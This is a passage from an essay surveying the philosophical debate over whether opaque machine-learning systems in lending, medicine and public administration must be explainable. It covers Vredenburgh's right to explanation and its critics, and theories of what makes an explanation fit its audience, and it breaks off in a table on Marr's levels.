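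A list of acceptable reasons also leaves out how much each one should count. A lender may know that income and debt are relevant without knowing whether high debt should lower the score by 50 points or 30. Training can supply the number without making the scorecard harder to read.

Robbins does see a use for explanations in research. If researchers learned that a diagnostic model relied on a particular eye colour, they could test whether that colour indicates the disease and, if so, write it into an ordinary program. Robbins also accepts openness about training data. But where a decision requires an explanation, Robbins considers the opacity of machine learning a reason not to use it.

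### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London comes closer to defending black-box models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and lithium for half a century without being sure why it stabilises mood. They had good reason to do so because both drugs worked. Reliance on theory, by contrast, has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

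London concludes that doctors should judge a diagnostic model by how well it performs in tests, as they would a drug. If the opaque model is more accurate, choosing a simpler one puts patients at risk. Without evidence of a compensating benefit, he writes, a blanket preference for simple models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote and dispute this phrase in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

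London reads the pneumonia case differently. In London's view, the neural network correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die under the care hospitals normally gave them. The mistake would have been to use it to predict how ill they would become without that care. London recommends specifying what a model is for and testing it for that use. This is good advice, but the researchers already knew what their model was for, and they noticed the mismatch because one of their models was readable.

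The comparison with drugs has a weakness. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it to this patient, for instance because it helped others with similar symptoms. Buijsman argues that a diagnostic model is more like the doctor than the drug, since it aids or replaces the doctor's judgement, and other doctors can normally question the reasons for a judgement. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information.

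Hatherley and colleagues dispute London's claim about accuracy without saying that hospitals should reject black boxes. They argue that a system can be accurate in tests without benefiting patients, because a doctor has to interpret the output and decide what to do about it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it do well. This tendency is more common when people perceive the system as opaque.

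A more accurate model could do less good if doctors act on its warnings less often. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that their doctors would miss unaided. An opaque model detects it in 95 of them and an interpretable model in 90. If the doctors act on 60% of the opaque model's warnings and 80% of the interpretable model's, the opaque model helps 57 patients and the interpretable one helps 72. These percentages are invented, and doctors may also follow a well-explained warning that is wrong. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues more generally that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability doesn't directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. Researchers also dispute whether interpretable models have to be less accurate.

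London could accept all this. The charge of prejudice applies only where nobody has shown that the simpler model brings other benefits, and London also wants trials that measure what happens to patients. Such a trial could show which model a particular hospital should use. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do before anyone has run one, and here Hatherley and colleagues seem right that accuracy alone shouldn't decide. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

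### Trust without insight

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a position close to London's using reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. For example, if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is usually right, doctors are justified in believing that the next dose is right too. Durán and Jongsma name four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is just a quirk of the model, the system's record of success and failure, and the judgement of experts.

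They also argue that explanation tools can't provide this trust. If a program colours the areas of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, the doctor has to trust the colouring, and checking that would take another tool. Buijsman replies that the regress can stop, because people can check some explanations against the model itself. If a lender says that £4,000 less debt would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can rerun it with £4,000 less debt. As Buijsman admits, this doesn't reveal how the model works as a whole.

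Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never need them. Both are putting safety first, and the prediction doesn't determine which is right.

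Sometimes part of that choice is already built into the system. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that recommends chemotherapy. If nobody can examine the grounds for the recommendation, the patient can't tell whether it gives more weight to a longer life than to less pain. Durán and Jongsma would have such a system rank several treatments, and the patient would hear the risks of each. The patient would then have a choice, but the same hidden weighting could determine the ranking.

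Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable model can become unreliable. In their example, a toxic factory causes severe cancers in one postal district, and a model correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from that district as serious. Five years later the factory closes, but the model still treats those scans as serious, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The model's good record would hide the problem, and overtreatment is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from needless surgery looks like a success. Someone who knew that the model relied on the postal district would at least have a reason to check it again when the factory closed.

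Durán and Jongsma don't reject insight into algorithms. They write that transparency, by which they mean information about an algorithm's inner workings, is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that the algorithm is reliable. Véliz and colleagues reasonably ask how this fits with Durán and Jongsma's claim that reliability does not require transparency.

### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

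People who make decisions are black boxes too. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observed that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. Society still lets them make important decisions and accepts their explanations. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if this much opacity is tolerable in people, it should be tolerable in machines, and that many proposed regulations set too high a standard. According to Ross's summary, Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for AI is appropriate even if it is a double standard.

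There are good reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A faulty model can affect everyone who applies to a bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles. The higher standard is also easier for a machine to meet, because investigators can run a model on the same application a thousand times and change one fact each time, which they can't do with a person. But these are mainly reasons to test models more thoroughly, which Krishnan would say is different from explaining them.

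Holding algorithms and people to a single standard would still require explanations. Ross notes that when much is at stake, people already expect a human decision-maker to give reasons that make sense to most others. A lender that met only this standard would have to tell a refused applicant more than that the computer made the decision. Zerilli and colleagues object to asking algorithms for more explanation than people can provide, but their view still allows asking for quite a lot.

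Ross thinks experts are a better comparison than ordinary people. Most patients can't judge a doctor's evidence or reasoning. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson can still have good reasons to believe the expert has good reasons. Ross thinks institutions give laypeople such reasons. Medical boards license doctors and can withdraw their licences, and independent experts often reach the same conclusion. If comparable institutions certified opaque models, people could responsibly rely on some of them.

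Ross sets demanding conditions for using an opaque model where a decision can seriously affect people's welfare. There must be no transparent process, human or automated, that could do the job equally well, taking fairness, speed and scale into account. The benefits of success must also outweigh the harms of failing and of not attempting the task. And if the model goes unexplained, it must be because nobody can explain it in the time available, rather than because nobody will pay for the work. A system that forecasts threats to the world's food supply might meet these conditions. A lender would find them harder to meet, because people and simple scorecards can already judge loans. Ross expects the conditions to rule out many of the opaque systems now in use.

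The analogy is weakest where nobody understands the model. A doctor's reasoning may be opaque to a patient, but other doctors can examine it, and the licensing system depends on this scrutiny. Ross admits that AI has no long history of successful certification, and suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs, or complete passes through its training data, instead of years. This is unconvincing because repeated passes through the same records add no new cases. Ross also suggests building several models with different designs and different data to see whether they agree. This is better, but only if the datasets don't share the same misleading pattern. Ten models trained on the pneumonia records might all have predicted that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

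### What disclosure costs

Even supporters of transparency accept that it has drawbacks. One is that explanations can gradually reveal trade secrets. If the lender tells a refused applicant the size of all three deductions and the cut-off, the letter contains the whole scorecard, and a competitor could copy it. The competitor would need far more letters to copy a model made of five thousand decision trees. The lender could protect itself by showing the full model to a regulator in confidence and sending applicants a narrower explanation, though how far the law should protect such secrets is a separate question.

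Another drawback of transparency is gaming, when people change the facts a model uses without changing what those facts are supposed to indicate. An applicant who knows that a recent move lowers the score might give a parent's address, which raises the score but leaves the risk of default the same. Paying off debts also raises the score, but it makes the applicant a safer borrower, so the lender should be pleased. The danger is therefore greatest for models that use facts that are easy to fake.

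Explanations can also expose other people's private information. Hatherley and colleagues describe a method that explains a diagnosis by showing the doctor a very similar case. A lender that used this method to explain loan decisions might show an applicant a neighbour's finances.

Security is the strongest reason for keeping some details from the public. If a bank explained exactly why it blocked each suspicious card payment, thieves could learn which payments would get through. Customers mainly need a quick way to confirm that a payment was theirs, and Robbins, who discusses this case, sees no reason to require an explanation. An inspector could still examine the system in private. Like the other drawbacks of transparency, the security risk is a reason to limit who sees which details, but rarely a reason to withhold them from everyone.

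The near-universal agreement on transparency therefore still holds in its modest form, which is that if two models do a job equally well, the one people can understand is better. Ross explicitly prefers that model, and none of the other critics gives a reason to prefer the opaque one. The critics do refute the stronger demand that every AI system be explainable, whatever its use. But their own proposals require a good deal of disclosure. An auditor can't test a lender for discrimination without seeing its decisions, and a doctor can't know that a diagnostic model is reliable if its maker hides the test results. Krishnan, London, and Durán and Jongsma don't support companies that keep such evidence secret.

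## What do decision-makers owe the people they decide about?

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a computer model for identifying poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

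Better testing would not fully answer Bax. Even if auditors had shown that the model was accurate on average, a fired teacher could still have asked what had counted against them. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people in this position have a right to an answer. Much of the later debate responds to that argument.

### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits what powerful people may do at their own discretion. Because such limits are a burden, a proposed right must protect an interest that is morally weighty, widespread and under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives. The burden must also be tolerable, which means that nobody could reasonably reject it, including the people who bear it.

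The interest in this case is informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities people need to look after themselves within an institution. Representation is the ability to have your interests and values taken into account when someone makes the rules. Agency is the ability to plan ahead to satisfy the rules, for example by spending three years on a qualification. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Agency depends on accountability, because three years of study make little sense if an employer can lose your certificate and refuse to correct the record.

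Josef K., the main character of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. He never learns what he is charged with or how the court works, so he can neither obey its rules nor prove his innocence. Vredenburgh's argument covers any institution that is opaque in this way, whether the cause is an algorithm or, as in the novel, a bureaucracy.

Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread across many offices. The people in charge may therefore act for bad reasons, or may not know how their rules affect everyone else. An institution is non-voluntary if people can't avoid its power, as with a court, or if it distributes something too important for people to realistically go without. Banks can qualify because some people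 can't pay for their education without credit.

Vredenburgh argues that an institution's power over people who can't leave it is legitimate only if they can follow its rules and correct mistakes. Most people already accept that punishment is illegitimate if the offender had no chance to obey the law. Similarly, competition for jobs or loans is unfair if only some applicants know the criteria.

Decision-makers must also have a duty to explain, since a right to an explanation would give little protection if it depended on their goodwill. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School that supports this point. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. Harvard D3, a research institute at the university, reports that their financial incentives affected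 how often they avoided explanations. This effect almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones. Participants seem to have been avoiding what they might learn about discrimination and their own pursuit of profit, and a loan officer who has avoided an explanation can't pass it on to the applicant.

### Which explanations, and at what cost?

Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation, both based on rules. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to argue for a different rule or to show that someone has misapplied this one. A causal explanation states the rule and what people in general can do to satisfy it, which helps them plan.

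A lender's normative explanation might be that it deducts 50 points for high debt because borrowers with high debts default more often. Its causal explanation might add that people who clear their most expensive debts first are more likely to keep up with a later loan, which is a fact about borrowers rather than about the lender's model. Vredenburgh prefers such facts partly because they discourage gaming.

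Would it be enough to give people evidence of unfairness without the reasons? Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency responsible.

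Behm never received an explanation, but the evidence was enough for his father, a lawyer. Most people don't have a lawyer in the family. Some employers check credit scores because they believe the scores indicate trustworthiness, which is doubtful. A rejected applicant who is told only that their credit score counted against them is unlikely to know that the employer made this assumption, and so can't challenge it.

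The condition about cost produces a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, a detailed one may be too hard for them to understand, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, along with free access to experts who help people use it.

A general description of how an algorithm works can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six. The algorithm would count about 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and the government would send them a bill. Once campaigners had publicised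 the method, people could see why their bills were wrong without needing an explanation of their own cases.

Free experts would do what caseworkers used to do. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. An expert who hears from many people can also notice patterns, such as a hundred applicants like Behm whom the same test has kept from getting jobs.

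How much a decision-maker has to explain depends on what is at stake. People have no right to an explanation of trivial decisions. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid procedures so opaque that nobody can learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided all the competitors are equally well placed. She suggested in a Stanford HAI interview (*HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*, 2020) that an employer might owe rejected applicants only a broad outline of the reasons.

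The argument is weakest where it uses a simple rule to describe a complex model. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, but allows rules that are only approximately true. Suppose a simple rule agrees with the lender's model on 95% of applications. Among 10,000 applicants, it would mispredict the model's decision for 500. Many of them probably have unusual circumstances, and may have the most reason to contest a decision. A free expert could tell them that the published rule doesn't fit their case, but might be unable to explain the decision.

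### Consideration, agency and consent

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus on what the decision-maker does before reaching a decision, whereas self-advocacy concerns what people can do with an explanation. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, which is a weighty reason against opaque systems. Some of the duties concern evidence, and the paper discusses accuracy, available evidence that the decision-maker ignores, and evidence that it is morally wrong to use. Others are practical, and concern the rule for turning evidence into a decision and the consideration due to the person as an agent.

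A lender could easily violate the duties about evidence. An applicant might attach a letter explaining that they missed three payments while in hospital, but a model that takes only numbers as input would not use it. If the model is opaque, the lender may also be unable to tell whether the model has inferred the applicant's religion from their purchases. In both cases the lender is at fault for how it made the decision, even if the applicant never asks for an explanation.

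This account also explains why someone could object to a well-written explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses referees in Nevada, who make legal decisions. Overworked officials could rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations, and generative AI could supply the reasons as well. The article raises the question of whether thinking is a duty that officials can't delegate. If it is, a claimant who receives three pages of good reasons that no official has thought about still hasn't received what they were owed.

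Another ground for explanation is deliberative agency, a person's capacity to decide what to do by weighing reasons. Someone refused a loan has to choose whether to try another lender, save for a year or give up their plan, and a refusal without an explanation doesn't help them decide. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) argues that opacity can undermine autonomy by hiding important ways of influencing an algorithm's results, even when the algorithm is reliable and fair.

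An explanation can help people deliberate even when they can't change the result. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a health insurer that rejects someone's request because of an existing condition. The person can't get rid of the condition but can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. Taken alone, though, this argument would extend the right to an explanation too far. A friend who stops calling without saying why also makes it harder to decide what to do, and few people think friends have a right to an explanation. The argument needs something like Vredenburgh's restriction to powerful institutions.

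Informed consent supports a duty to explain for a different reason. When an applicant lets a lender use their bank records, neither of them can list everything a learning system will later find in those records, so the agreement is incomplete and the applicant has to trust the lender to use the records acceptably. On this view, consent commits the lender to account afterwards for what it did, because it could not say everything beforehand. This argument works best for people who could have refused. Someone who has to accept a credit check to rent a flat has hardly consented to it, and Vredenburgh's argument, which starts from the lack of choice, suits them better.

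Ordinary people interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) mentioned several of these grounds. An American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others valued explanations as a sign of respect or goodwill. But participants also gave reasons for not needing one: they might not understand it, it might come at a bad time, or the reason for the decision might be obvious.

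### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of how a system reached a decision may not show that the decision was correct. Suppose a loan applicant owes four times their yearly income, so almost any lender would turn them down. One lender's model does turn them down, but because of their postcode rather than their debts. The postcode truthfully explains the refusal but is a poor justification for it, while the debts would be a good justification but played no part in the decision.

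A decision can also be wrong when the explanation for it is true. If a credit bureau sends a lender a stranger's debts and the lender rejects the applicant because of them, the lender's letter can correctly cite those debts as the reason.

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that explanations of algorithms would need motivating reasons, which they can't provide, while justifications need only normative ones. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise want more justification and criticise current methods for concentrating on description. But they hold that decision subjects also have a right to understand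 how the system produced their result.

Kolářová and Schmude have the better position, because justifications alone can hide a bad process. A lender that refuses applicants because of their postcode could cite one person's debts and another's recent change of job. Each refusal letter would sound reasonable, and the applicants would have no way to know that the lender regularly accepts people with the same debts and job changes from other parts of the city. To contest a refusal properly, people need to know which facts the lender used and why it thinks those facts should count.

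### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason. Public reason is the idea that those who hold political power should justify it in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. In their view, each of these rights is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get people what they need. For example, if a loan officer reviews every refusal afresh, a wrongly refused applicant may get the loan without learning why the model rejected the application.

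They also object that supporters of the right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. This objection is weaker against Vredenburgh, whose argument also applies to human bureaucracies.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Whether they can support one also depends on the burden of providing explanations. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, and 50 of the refusals rest on mistakes that only the applicant could spot. Nobody knows in advance which 50, so the lender has to write to everyone. If each letter costs £1, that is £200 for each mistake, which seems cheap when the mistake denies someone a loan. But if the lender could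 write accurate letters only by switching to a simpler model that makes 100 more mistakes, the switch would add more mistakes than the letters would help catch.

Taylor doubts that the lender could write adequate letters. An explanation should identify something that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for the person's purpose. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. That fact made a difference, but the applicant may want to know why it did. The bank might treat a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or as a sign of wealth, which is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. The applicant needs to know the reason behind the rule to judge whether the decision was fair.

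This leads Taylor to several objections. It is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in very complex systems. Even if they can, a model may have no more reasons for its decision than a cloud has for raining on you. Companies do have reasons, but they often keep them secret. And if people did have a right to all this information, banks, hospitals and police forces would face far more scrutiny than bank managers ever did. Taylor accepts that such a change might be justified, but thinks the burden it would impose makes the case for a right harder to prove.

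The objection about reasons is less damaging than it looks. Vredenburgh's normative explanation would come from the lender, which chose what the model should predict, what data to use and where to set the cut-off. If the lender keeps its reasons secret, that is an argument for making it disclose them. But if the model found a pattern by itself, the lender may be able to say only that the pattern predicted default in the past. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) replies that complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation, which is true but leaves open how often one is available.

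Taylor would judge automated decisions by their outcomes instead. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams in Britain, an automated calculation gave lower grades to students from underperforming schools. On Taylor's approach, such an outcome can be enough to condemn a system, without anyone having to find out what went on inside it or what its makers intended. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this approach would serve each aim behind the demand for explanation, such as protecting individual autonomy.

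Having to give reasons may make people decide more carefully, but *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) finds that explanations of AI systems for end users largely fail to serve this purpose, and warns that they could also manipulate those users. A program that adds reasons to a finished score can't reconsider that score while writing them, but its developers can reconsider their work. In the Stanford HAI interview, Vredenburgh hoped that engineers who expected to have to justify a system would build a better one.

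A newer objection applies even to explanations that are possible and affordable. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy, but say that an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it) to serve that interest. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria rather than set them in advance.

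Hiring a designer is a decision of this kind. An employer could announce that it will choose the candidate with the most experience and the best degree, and every candidate could then check the result. But the best designer may be good in a way that the employer recognises only on seeing their work. An employer that has to give reasons outsiders can verify will be tempted to count years and degrees instead, and will make worse choices. Cordasco and Véliz find this conflict between verifiable reasons and good choices in human decisions, and a structurally similar one in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to "thick" explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular cases.

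This argument doesn't apply to a large class of decisions. Tax offices and welfare agencies apply criteria already laid down, and they can't plausibly say that they are still discovering them. Lending is harder to classify, because the lender knows it wants repayment but uses the model to find what predicts it. Vredenburgh had already allowed more abstract explanations for benefits such as jobs, so the two sides disagree least about hiring, where the conflict with accuracy is likely to be greatest.

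### Could audits, appeals or compensation do the job?

Supporters and opponents of a right to explanation want many of the same things, including fair treatment and the correction of mistakes. They disagree about whether institutions can provide these without explaining individual decisions.

Audits can find patterns of unfair treatment that no single letter would reveal. Vredenburgh also relies on such patterns and would have employers justify their methods once the statistics look suspicious. But these audits won't catch an individual error, such as a stranger's debts in one person's file.

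Appeals address individual cases, but a new decision based on the same file will repeat the mistake unless the applicant knows what to correct. Vredenburgh points out that appeals and explanations depend on each other, because an appeals process is useless to people who can't tell whether they should appeal, and people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision if they have nowhere to appeal.

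Compensation works well for mistakes that affect many people in the same way. Once the Australian government knew its method was faulty, it could refund everyone it had wrongly billed without explaining each bill. It is harder to compensate people for loans they should have received, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Applicants also can't learn from compensation for a past refusal how to get their next loan, although they might learn this from published rules.

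Someone who cares only about outcomes can't assume that these substitutes are better. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that explainable systems are often better even when judged by outcomes alone. A more accurate model can produce worse results overall if the people who oversee it can't tell when to intervene and nobody is properly accountable for its errors.

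Individual explanations are hardest to replace when only the decision subject would recognise that the information used is false. To reveal such a mistake, a lender has to tell the applicant which facts counted against them and where it got those facts, but it doesn't have to disclose its whole model. An explanation would help much less if the lender refused someone because of a pattern that nobody can name, and a good audit may protect that person better.

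## What makes an explanation fit its purpose and its audience?

A letter explaining a loan refusal may help the applicant recognise that the lender counted somebody else's debts, but be useless to the engineer who maintains the lender's model. Philosophers studied such differences long before anyone wanted explanations of machine learning. They start by distinguishing the explanandum, the fact to be explained, from the explanans, whatever explains it. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020), a report by the British health-policy think tank PHG Foundation, uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The explosion is the explanandum, and the failure of the O-ring seals is the explanans. The astronauts' previous jobs are also facts about the flight, but they do not explain the explosion.

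Most why-questions also contain a contrast, which people usually leave unspoken. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil.

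A refused loan applicant who asks "Why?" could be comparing the refusal with any of several other outcomes, or foils. If they want to know why the lender refused the loan rather than granting it, the answer may be their debts. If they want to know why the lender didn't offer a smaller loan, the answer may be that it never lends less than £5,000. If they want to know why they were refused this year after getting a loan last year with the same income and debts, the answer may be that the lender has since raised its cut-off. All of these answers can be true, but only the one that addresses the applicant's foil answers their question.

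*Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only has to understand the difference between two cases. If two applicants differ only in their debts, the lender can explain why it accepted one and refused the other without explaining how its model treats income.

### What people expect from an explanation

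*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

Two of Miller's main findings are that everyday explanations are contrastive and that they are selective. People pick one or two causes from a very large number. An adult can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang. Biases affect which causes people pick, and researchers have studied, for instance, how the choice depends on whether a cause was unusual and whether somebody could have controlled it. A lender's explanation may therefore satisfy an applicant because it names the sort of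 cause people prefer, even if another cause mattered more.

Miller also found that people respond better to causes than to probabilities, and writes that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless its cause is explained too. An applicant who is told that people who have recently moved default more often will still wonder why moving matters. This is a problem for machine learning, because a lender may know that its model found a pattern without knowing what causes it.

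Finally, explanations are social. The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and chooses what to say according to what they think the other person already believes. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs instead of six. When the user asks how it knows that, it highlights the legs. The user then objects that an octopus has eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. A single answer at the start would have covered all this only if the program could have predicted the questions.

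Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a formal pragmatics of explanation*, suggest that most of the interesting features of explanation come from combining ordinary causal thinking with how conversation ordinarily works. If they are right, designers don't need a special theory of what people want from AI. But Miller's evidence is mostly about how people explain events and human behaviour, and it shows what they find natural rather than what they need. For example, an applicant may be satisfied with an explanation that gives one cause, even if they need to know two to contest the decision.

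The word "why" has another ambiguity, which Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can mean "how did this come about?", as in "Why are planets spherical?", or "what is this for?", as in "Why are ball bearings spherical?" A lender can say what a deduction is for if its staff chose it, but not if training produced it.

### Explaining as an act

Some philosophers think explanations should not be studied apart from the people who give them. They treat explaining as a speech act, J. L. Austin's term for something a person does by speaking, such as promising or resigning. Ordish and colleagues contrast urging with persuading: saying "I urge you to shut the door" is enough to urge someone, but saying "I persuade you" doesn't persuade them. Explaining is usually classed with urging, so a lender can explain a refusal to an applicant who still doesn't understand it. But the aim of explaining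 is to make something understandable to someone, and a lender that writes only to satisfy a legal requirement may use the words of an explanation without having that aim.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein distinguished correct explanations from good ones. A page of equations showing how the moon's gravity causes the tides can be correct, but it would be a poor explanation for a six-year-old. A good explanation also has to suit the interests, beliefs and abilities of its audience, so no explanation is good for everyone.

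Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turn this idea into a definition of explainability. On their definition, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for a particular purpose. They connect understanding with inference because a person can know many facts about a thing without understanding it. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he says he doesn't understand it, because his purpose is now to repair it.

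On this definition, whether a model is explainable depends on the audience and the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with severe brain injuries will regain consciousness. It was 88% accurate on patients whose records were not used to train it. The model is interpretable because it simply adds up nine weighted facts about the patient, and researchers can easily compare those facts with earlier studies of the brain.

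A doctor deciding whether to introduce the model at a different hospital needs to know more. One of its most important predictors is activity in a brain network that depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can also affect. If these are more common among the new hospital's patients, the predictions may be wrong, and neuroscientists don't know enough to say whether they will be. A doctor treating a patient whose blood test contradicts the model needs to know how much weight to give each result. The model is equally simple in all these situations, but it is well explained only for the researchers. Making it simpler would not help the doctors, because they need more knowledge about the brain.

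People discussing whether something is explainable have a purpose in mind, and they may disagree about what the audience should be able to do. Nyrup and Robinson don't say that the audience's wishes settle which purpose matters. For example, an applicant may only want to know when they can reapply, while a campaigner thinks the applicant should also be able to detect discrimination. Nyrup and Robinson's definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about ethics rather than about the model.

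This view is called explanatory pragmatism, and it is still disputed. Ordish and colleagues take no position on whether every explanation depends on context, but they think explanations of medical AI should be judged in context. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation in medical AI. Nyrup and several colleagues have since revised the theory. According to the abstract in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), they now describe explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information, which brings the theory closer to Miller's imaginary conversation.

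### Disclosure is not communication

If explaining is an act directed at someone, publishing information is not enough. Onora O'Neill made a related point about public life in *Trust and Transparency*, one of the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, where she argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. Ordish and colleagues draw on her later work, in which she says that transparency requires only that certain information be disclosed, whether or not it is relevant to anyone or easy for them to follow.

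In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) use "transparency" only for cases where an audience can get information that it understands and that is sufficient for its purpose. By that definition, a lender that published all its decision trees would not be transparent to the applicant. O'Neill would say that the lender was transparent but that this did little good. The difference is mostly verbal, but it matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a lender could obey a rule requiring "transparency" in O'Neill's sense without helping any applicants.

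O'Neill also rejects simply increasing trust as the cure for a lack of it. People should trust what is trustworthy, and they need evidence to judge what is. Ordish and colleagues cite a survey in which only 7% of consumers trusted algorithmic tools for diagnosis. That is too low if the tools are reliable, but it may be about right if they aren't. Suppose a careful lender and a careless one both start sending friendly explanations, and their customers trust them more. The careless lender's customers are worse off, because they are less likely to check its work. Good explanations would have raised trust in the careful lender and lowered it in the careless one.

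### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives a more detailed account of who needs to know what. Zednik starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and adds that the relevant elements of a system depend on a person's role. The roles come from earlier work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues. At a bank, operators enter the data, executors use the results to make decisions, creators build and maintain the system, and examiners check that it is lawful and safe. Decision subjects are people such as loan applicants, and data subjects are the past customers whose records trained the model.

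Zednik matches these roles to questions taken from David Marr, who argued in 1982 that scientists should explain vision and other mental abilities at three levels. The computational level covers what a system does and why that suits its surroundings. The algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

| Question | Marr's level | Example from lending | Who mainly asks |
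|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | Which risk score does it give for these entries on the form? | Operators |
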